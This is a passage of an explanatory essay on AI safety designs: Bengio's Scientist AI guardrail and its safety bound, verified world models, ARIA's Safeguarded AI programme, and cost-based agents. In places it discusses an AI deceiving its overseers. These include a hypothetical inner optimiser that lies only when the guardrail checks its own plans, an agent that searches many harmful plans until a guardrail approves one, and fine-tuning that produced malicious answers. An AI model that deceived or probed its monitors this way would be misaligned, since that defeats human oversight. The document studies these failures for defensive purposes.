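where Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data. To see what this involves, imagine listing every possible causal model of the world. Each is a program that works out whether a statement is true from the statement's causes and some random noise, like the two equations for the storm and the needle. The prior might give more weight to shorter programs. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of programs that account well for the records, and the posterior averages their answers. Nobody could do this calculation exactly, so the network has to approximate it.

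The Predictor can answer directly or with help from the Explainer, a model in the same stage that proposes hidden statements that could help explain the matter in question. When it uses the Explainer, the Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over them to produce the final answer. When a record states that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. This makes the Predictor estimate the probability that the claim is true, even in subjects such as history, where the data contain many claims and few verified facts. The Explainer can propose nonsense because the Predictor evaluates every proposal.

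In the third stage, deployment, a guardrail determines whether to release the answer. The designers choose a harmful event, H, and the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H, p, with and without the answer's release. It withholds the answer if release would increase the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a threshold, α. The guardrail is ordinary code that people can inspect. Because it relies on predictions about interventions, the Predictor must have learned causes and not only correlations.

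### One question from start to finish

Suppose the fish in a shop has spoiled, and the owner asks whether the freezer broke last night. As before, the freezer breaks on 2 per cent of nights, and the fish spoils on 90 per cent of those nights and 5 per cent of other nights. The night watchman's log lists the freezer as having run normally.

1. Contextualization records the spoiled fish as a fact, because a laboratory has tested it. The log entry becomes "the watchman wrote that the freezer ran normally".
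2. The Explainer proposes two hidden statements. One is "the freezer ran normally", which the rule about claims requires. The other is "the watchman checked the freezer".
3. The Predictor evaluates them. Suppose it has learned that the watchman checks on half of all nights and reports honestly when he does, but writes "ran normally" when he doesn't bother to check. Given the spoiled fish and the entry, the probability that he checked is 0.42. If he did, the freezer did not break. If he didn't, his entry carries no information and the probability that it broke is 0.27, as it would be without the log. The average is 0.58 × 0.27, or about 0.16.
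4. The guardrail is there to prevent food poisoning. Telling the owner about last night's freezer does not make poisoning more likely, so the owner gets the answer 0.16, and can also see the hidden statements behind it.

A system that repeated the log would have reported that the freezer was fine. Suppose the owner instead asks whether customers would notice the spoiled fish under a strong sauce. If an answer would raise the probability of food poisoning from 1 to 5 per cent, the log-odds would rise by 1.65. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 for that rise would withhold the answer.

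The Predictor would be less useful where its data leave the causes unclear. The weather station's records, for example, fit both a model in which storms move the needle and one in which the needle causes storms. If both models remained equally probable, the best estimate of the chance of a storm after somebody pushes the needle down would be about 0.55, halfway between the two models' estimates. In practice, what people have written about barometers would settle the matter. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Scientist AI would accept such ambiguity and have no drive to run experiments to resolve it. That removes one reason for it to interfere with the world, but it also means that somebody else has to run them.

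### Training without rewards for consequences

The central rule of the design is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives its answers. Developers train it on a fixed dataset, solely to match the posterior. The rule prohibits reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well their forecasts turned out after release. Developers can add later events to the dataset for a future version, but only as ordinary records.

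The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats each answer as an intervention, do(answer = q), and estimates what would follow from different values of q. In the bank example, it would predict that publishing 0.95 leads to a run, but training would not reward it for preferring 0.95 to 0.3.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule, based on symmetry. Suppose the Predictor forecasts whether a counter on a number line will move left or right, and the chance of a move to the right equals whatever it forecasts, within certain limits. Every forecast within those limits is accurate, so the Predictor could steer the counter anywhere and still be accurate. But this world is the same when reflected in a mirror. A Predictor with the same symmetry must give a move to the right from +3 the same probability as a move to the left from −3. It can't steer the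 counter to +5, because it would have to favor moves to the right from both places. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. The paper proves that the ideal posterior has this kind of symmetry, but leaves open exactly how the formal version relates to the practical rule.

The rule would be hard to follow strictly. If a company withdraws a Predictor because of its effects on customers and then adjusts the design of the next one, it is selecting by consequences, though much more slowly than reinforcement learning does.

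When publishing a forecast changes the outcome, the code around the Predictor has to choose which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that it could choose blindly, for instance by taking the least definite forecast. Bengio and colleagues also allow it to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, as long as people can inspect the criterion. With either method, the code would publish 0.3 for the bank.

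Sometimes no forecast is consistent with its own effects. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast probability of a jam is above 0.5. The true probability might then be 0.1 after a forecast above 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. In that case the code can publish 0.5, the forecast closest to the probability that results from it. All of this requires the Predictor to correctly predict what would happen after answers it never gives, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

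### The safety bound

Even without a reward for steering, training might produce a harmful Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They argue that such Predictors are extremely rare, because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together.

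Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, meant to prevent severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Causing that harm might take 100 unsafe replies to each user, so the guardrail would have to wrongly pass 10,000 replies. If 1 per cent of possible Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

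The theorem itself does not assume independence. It sorts possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. It then uses two numbers:

- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random.
- C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

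The probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million. This bound holds at every step of training, including the last. The proof takes only a few lines because it averages over the bands, but it is difficult to show that C and R are small.

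| What the safety case needs | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior does not favour one future over another that its prior treats as equivalent | Proved |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band (small R) | Argued from the number of errors that must fit together |
| Training does not make them much more common (small C) | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
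| Statements written as facts come to mean what people intend by them | Argued, and open to testing |
| The guardrail is strict enough even with a perfect Predictor | Assumed, and developers must check it for each use |

The argument for a small R depends on how many separate errors the harm requires. In the chatbot example, all 10,000 errors could have a single cause, such as the Predictor underestimating the harm that flattery does. The share of dangerous Predictors would then be closer to 1 per cent than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper's appendix allows for this by counting only effectively independent errors, and it notes that the sparsity can collapse, but it does not show that the number of independent errors is large for any real harm. Neural networks often generalise broadly enough for one flaw to affect many answers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model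 to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The Predictor would have a different training objective, so the same thing need not happen to it, but the result shows that many bad answers can have one cause.

No one can currently calculate C or R either. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove that claim.

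The assumption in the last row of the table is also demanding, because small risks add up. If a harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of 20 answers raises its log-odds by 0.45, every answer stays below a threshold of 0.5. But if the increases add, the probability after all 20 answers is about 45 per cent.

For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper offers a simpler result that does not depend on C or R. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the whole system is then as safe as the posterior behind its guardrail. This result holds only in the limit, so it gives no guarantee about the Predictors at earlier stages of training.

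### Could it develop goals anyway?

Many safety researchers worry that a network trained for one purpose could come to contain an "inner optimiser", a part that pursues some other goal. It might answer honestly almost everywhere and lie only when the guardrail queries it about a plan that serves that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that those lies would have to form a coordinated pattern, which is the case their theorem covers. They also require the Explainer to break its reasoning into statements, each of which the Predictor evaluates separately. A dishonest conclusion should then be inconsistent with the probabilities of the steps leading to it. They admit this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network may encode knowledge that it can't express in words.

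Another of their safeguards is that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which should make a long plan harder to carry out. This safeguard may be weaker than it looks, because the same network answers every question and its answers can follow a common rule without any memory. The guardrail may also include earlier questions in the context.

Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. But they think experiments with converted language models could provide some evidence about the approach. These experiments would be much cheaper, but their results might partly reflect what the original model had learned.

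### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only harm from the Predictor's own misalignment. It does not cover harm by people who misuse an honest Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, the Predictor will give no warning. This is not a failure under the theorem, which measures danger by the posterior rather than by the truth.

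Bengio and colleagues also exclude inputs that attackers have designed to fool the system, deliberately skewed data, and interacting Predictors. They assume that saying nothing is the safe choice, which would often be wrong in an emergency room. Designers also still have to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that withstood strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that the guardrail can work with a less perfect definition, partly because the Predictor can consider several interpretations of it.

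### Putting the Predictor inside an agent

Anyone with an accurate Predictor can turn it into an agent by listing possible actions, asking it how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carrying out the one most likely to succeed. The Predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the combined system would act on whatever goal its user chose.

Critics used to raise this as an objection, and Bengio now plans for it. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that LawZero would first build a guardrail for existing agents and then an agent based on the same principles. That agent would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The safety paper's guarantee does not cover such agents.

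A guardrail is also much more likely to fail against a capable agent than against ordinary questions. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that tries 50,000 different harmful plans has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio described this problem in the interview and compared it to jailbreaking, in which people search for inputs that get past a model's safety training. He proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject plans for which reliability is low. This would work only if the estimates stayed accurate for the unusual plans that a long search turns up. Even then, the guardrail would probably also reject many unfamiliar but good plans.

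### Would it be useful enough, and soon enough?

An AI that only makes predictions, and sometimes declines to, has to compete with agents that write software and run errands. Bengio and colleagues argue that their design need not lose any ability, because the recast data keep everything in the original text and add information about its source. They say a good enough Predictor could reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. But they have not tested this, and describe it as an engineering requirement.

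Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, doubted that the design would be more capable than current systems, because if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their existing methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin reports critics' view that Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio's other answer is to slow the competition between companies. He wants them to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

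Developing the Predictor late would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one. As a guardrail, it has to predict the consequences of an agent's plans, which becomes harder as agents' world models surpass its own.

There is little experimental evidence so far. LawZero's list of its own work, *Research*, includes one experiment, which tested existing language models rather than a Scientist AI. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and they could often detect with perfect accuracy that researchers had tampered with their activations. The list may be incomplete, as it leaves out the safety paper. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

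Researchers could test some of the assumptions on a small prototype. Bengio and colleagues propose asking a Predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about x or about somebody's claim that x. They would also translate or rephrase a statement and check that its probability stays the same. If the Predictor gave a popular falsehood the same high probability as the statement that people claim it, contextualization would have failed at its main task.

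## Can plans be checked against a world model before they are carried out?

The Scientist AI's guardrail would withhold an answer if a trained network estimated that releasing it made harm too likely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test for powerful AI systems, in which a separate program would have to prove a limit on the harm a plan could do before the plan takes effect. The paper compares this with progress in bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

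### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system carried out a given plan.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example "the probability that the robot hits anyone on this trip is at most 1 per cent".
- The verifier works out whether the plan meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that other people can check.

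The system that makes the plan can be a network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the plan. But the verifier needs the world model, because whether an output harms anyone depends on what happens afterwards. Without it, the verifier could prove only things about the system's outputs, such as that a chatbot never prints a certain word.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and a system like Dreamer would belong there. At level 2, a network learns causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already accept. At level 3, experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics. The emphasis on causal models makes sense because a plan is an intervention and could break the correlations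 that a verifier relied on.

The verifier only has to check a proof, which is far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of code can do the checking, so people could let an AI system they don't trust search for the proof.

The specification is easy to write for collisions but very hard for a rule such as "never give harmful advice". Designers can use a measurable substitute, but a planner that searches extensively may find a plan that satisfies the substitute and still causes harm. For example, a robot could stay within any limit on collisions while parked in front of a fire exit.

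Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model may be much simpler than a policy. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down a policy that short for playing well. This is a good reason to check plans against a model instead of trying to understand the planner. Chess is a favorable example, though, because people invented its rules and so know them exactly.

### A correct proof about the wrong floor

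Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine, and its specification allows a 1 per cent chance of a collision per trip. The short route crosses five stretches of wet floor. According to the world model, the robot slips on each stretch with probability 0.01, and its brakes then regain control with probability 0.9. If they don't, the robot hits somebody. The risk is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per stretch, or 1 − 0.999⁵ for the route, which is about 0.5 per cent.

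The verifier does not have to calculate every possible trip. It can use a certificate, which is a function V that assigns a number to each state. The certificate is valid if three conditions hold:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state where harm has occurred.
- Whatever the state, V does not increase on average at the next step.

The probability of ever reaching harm is then at most the value of V at the start, by a standard theorem. For the robot, let V be 0.001 times the number of wet stretches left, and 1 after a collision. With k stretches left, the average value after the next one is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.001(k − 1), which is at most 0.001k. The certificate is therefore valid, and since V starts at 0.005, the risk is at most 0.005.

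But the engineers had measured the brakes on dry floors. On wet floors, the brakes regain control only half the time. The true risk is 0.005 per stretch and about 2.5 per cent for the route, well over the limit. Every step of the proof is correct, but it uses the wrong transition probability for the brakes regaining control.

The robot could also have taken a longer, safe route using the lift. The model accurately estimates this route's risk at 0.8 per cent. The verifier approves both routes, and the planner picks the short one because it is faster, even though it is dangerous.

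For more complicated systems, a neural network can learn the certificate and a verifier can then check it. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) illustrates the current scale. Its method verified certificates for a pendulum and for random processes with three to five variables, for which an earlier method had failed to find a valid one. A model of a busy hospital would need many more variables.

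### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Nine teams began work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team planned safeguards for AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

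The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 it stopped an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably be developed anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications such as power grids. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a less risky way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot, in case developers held back the most dangerous models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that developers might hold these models back.

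Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives another reason in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs, and it will apply them first to cybersecurity. These reasons concern timing and politics, so they don't show that the gatekeeper was technically impossible, but they do mean that the programme, which ends in 2027, is unlikely to find out whether it was.

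Its results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, of which 15 were still active in August 2026. One of these belongs to Fernando Rosas, who showed how compression can make a world model unreadable. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In cybersecurity, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams can get £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to write software with machine-checked proofs of its security. They will work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break each system. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of the first call.

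Software suits this approach better than hospitals do. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its language, so a model of it can be almost exact. Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several cryptographic guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and could not verify those versions. The proofs cover parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and no proof about a protocol can rule out someone tricking a user into showing them the screen.

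### Safety as a cost

LeCun would build the check into the agent's own planning. In a position paper from 2022, he described an agent that runs possible actions through its world model and scores the predicted results with a cost module. The designers fix one part of this module, the intrinsic cost, and a second part learns to estimate intrinsic costs further in the future. The agent then looks for the actions that minimise the total:

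Σₜ [ task cost(ŝₜ) + safety cost(ŝₜ) ],

where ŝₜ is the state the model predicts at time t. LeCun has since called this "objective-driven AI". He argues that such an agent would be safer than a language model, because it would have to satisfy its safety objectives every time it chose an action.

The same model would both make the plan and judge its safety, with no independent verifier. The hospital robot would therefore make the same mistake. Suppose each minute adds a penalty of 1, a collision adds 1,000, and the two routes take 5 and 10 minutes. Under the faulty model, the expected penalty is 5 + 5 = 10 for the short route and 10 + 8 = 18 for the long one, so the robot takes the short one. The true expected penalty for that route is about 5 + 25 = 30.

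A finite safety penalty also lets the agent trade safety for speed. If each minute added a penalty of 10, the short route would total 75 and the long one 108, so the robot would take the dangerous route even with a perfect model. Designers can prevent this by replacing the safety penalty with a strict limit, which amounts to a safety specification.

Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write intrinsic costs that would make a very capable agent behave well. A cost for collisions is feasible, but one for making people suffer raises the same problem as building an artificial drive for compassion.

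There is evidence that the design works when designers can define the hazard. SafeDreamer, which Weidong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, added predictions of safety violations to a Dreamer world model and used them in planning. Simulated robots learned to do their tasks with almost no violations. However, such an agent learns to predict violations from experience that includes them. That is acceptable in a simulator, but nobody could train an agent on repeated examples of a real catastrophe.

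### Small errors and hard searches

Both designs depend on predictions that may cover many steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that meets the specification in the model will also meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this minimum probability is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000.

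Errors can also compound, because the model starts each prediction from the previous one. Suppose a model adds an error of 1 millimetre to its estimate of a robot's position at each step, and each step also increases the existing error by 10 per cent. The total error is 16 millimetres after 10 steps and 1.2 metres after 50. If each step reduced the existing error by 10 per cent instead, the total would never exceed 10 millimetres. Long predictions are therefore feasible for some systems, such as a room with a thermostat, but not for others, such as a ball in a pinball machine.

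Searching through more plans makes the model's errors more harmful. A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, which is often one that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's errors about them are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model will overrate its top-ranked plan by about 2.5, or by about 3.9 if there are 10,000 plans. A more thorough search therefore makes the planner more likely to choose a plan that the model badly overrates, and a verifier that uses the same model will not catch the mistake.

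Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this in 2018. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a simulation that their network had learned from the game Doom. In one version, the agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. The researchers could make the simulation harder to exploit by raising its "temperature", which makes the predictions more random. The scores below are the average number of time steps the agent survived:

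| Temperature | In the learned simulation | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the agent that did best in the simulation was no better than random there. More randomness helped a lot, but too much made the agent worse again.

Some critics conclude that the world is too complex for useful guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They seem right about this. They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if accurate models of the world were possible. This is less convincing as a defence of verification, because a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves and has to use a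 model that people can trust, while a dangerous system needs only one plan that works.

### How to make a planner more cautious

One remedy is to penalise plans that rely on uncertain predictions. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, trains several networks on the same recordings and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the predictions are uncertain. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk at an angle from recordings of it walking straight ahead. MOPO scored over 2,500, while the method it builds on, which has no penalty, scored less than 100.

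This works only if the networks' uncertainty is high where their predictions are likely to be wrong. Several networks trained on braking on dry floors may all confidently predict the same wrong number for wet ones. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn that uncertainty estimates can become less reliable when conditions change.

A verifier can also assume the worst case consistent with the data. Suppose the hospital has recorded 30 slips, and the brakes regained control after 27 of them. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of regaining control is at least 0.76. At that rate the short route has a risk of 1.2 per cent, so the verifier would reject it and the robot would take the lift. If the brakes had regained control after 270 of 300 slips, the lower limit would be about 0.87 and the short route would pass. That would be reasonable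 if the slips had happened on wet floors, but if they had happened on dry ones, the extra data would only narrow the estimate around the wrong rate.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) measured how well this kind of caution works. The method uses recorded episodes to build a "shield", a program that restricts what an agent can do, regardless of which controller chooses its actions. The researchers tested it on a small grid where moves slip with probability 0.16. They knew the exact risks but gave the method only the recordings. Without the shield, the worst possible controller was almost certain to reach an unsafe state.

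The researchers set a limit of 10 per cent on this risk and asked for certificates that would hold with 95 per cent confidence. In all 100 trials at each amount of data, the true risk stayed below both the limit and the certified value. If the certificates had been wrong 5 per cent of the time, 100 successes in a row would have had a less than 1 per cent chance of happening, so the method was more cautious than necessary. More data reduced this excess caution. For one shield, the certified risk fell from 18.9 per cent with 3,000 recorded episodes to 2.3 per cent with 120,000.

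This is good evidence that a learned model can support valid guarantees when the world stays the same and is small enough to sample thoroughly. It also shows that caution requires a lot of data, even on a small grid.

Frequent replanning, as in model predictive control, helps too. In the example where errors grow by 10 per cent a step, a robot that measured its position every five steps would never be off by more than about 6 millimetres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving plans for a limited period, after which the system must obtain a new proof or move to a safe state. But replanning can't undo a collision, and it is too late to replan if the early steps of a plan have already ruled out every safe option.

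A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. Switching the main system off instead could be dangerous, for example in a moving car. If the hospital robot's brakes failed after three of its first four slips, the monitor should raise the alarm, because the model gives such a bad run a probability of less than 0.4 per cent. But by then the robot would have hit three people, so it would be better to monitor something that comes before the harm, such as water on the floor.

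Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, similarly argues that a self-driving car validated under certain conditions has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold and work out what any change means for safety. For example, its model has to predict how worse visibility changes the risk of a collision, which takes causal knowledge and not just a correlation.

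Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence about such methods: the accuracy of the model, the quality of the plans, the resulting behaviour, and safety in long-term real-world use. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The tests of MOPO, SafeDreamer and the shield measured behaviour in simulated environments, so they provide no evidence about safety in long-term real-world use. Wang and colleagues also note in their survey that few studies trace an error from a prediction to its consequences.

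To connect the levels, Wang and colleagues suggest looking for "decision-critical" errors, which change which plans count as safe or how the planner ranks them. The hospital robot's error about its brakes is decision-critical, while an error about the colour of the floor would not be. Average prediction accuracy counts both as errors and may hide the decision-critical one.

All these remedies address accidental errors. An attacker who can tamper with the training data, the sensors or the model's updates can create errors where they do the most damage. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that a defence's success against random faults is not evidence that it will work against an attacker who adapts to it.

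### What people believe and how they react

Even a perfect model of floors and brakes doesn't predict what the people in the corridor will do. A nurse who thinks the robot has seen her may walk in front of it, while another in the same position may wait because she thinks it hasn't. A model that contains only their positions and speeds would make the same prediction for both.

Mental World Modeling, a framework from 2026, adds people's beliefs, desires and intentions to the physical state. *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that relatively weak language models using the framework could predict actions better than stronger models without it. The hardest part was predicting how physical and mental states change together. For example, a spill may make a nurse think the corridor is closed, so she takes another route and meets the robot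 there. The result suggests that current world models leave out useful information. It does not show that the predictions are reliable enough for a safety proof, which depends on the rare occasions when people act unexpectedly.

People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars, which would invalidate earlier safety tests. The economist Robert Lucas similarly argued in 1976 that patterns in past data may disappear once a government policy relies on them, because people adjust to the policy.

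To avoid having to predict people accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. If the robot moves slowly enough to stop whether the nurse waits, crosses or turns back, the verifier needs no information about her beliefs. But a long list can rule out nearly every useful plan. If the list includes the nurse running straight at the robot, the only safe plan may be for the robot to stay in the cupboard. The method is also much harder to apply to advice or persuasion, where the possible reactions are almost unlimited and the harm may lie in what somebody comes to believe.

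### The same model can serve other aims

A better world model makes an agent more capable whatever its aims, even if people built the model to check plans. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would screen orders for synthetic DNA and reject sequences that could help to make a pathogen. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease, and somebody designing a pathogen would want the same information.

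The verifier restrains only systems whose owners choose to use it, so developers would also have to control access to the world model. They could limit the damage by keeping each model narrow. A model of one hospital's corridors is of little use to anyone planning harm elsewhere, but it also can't check the plans of a general-purpose agent.
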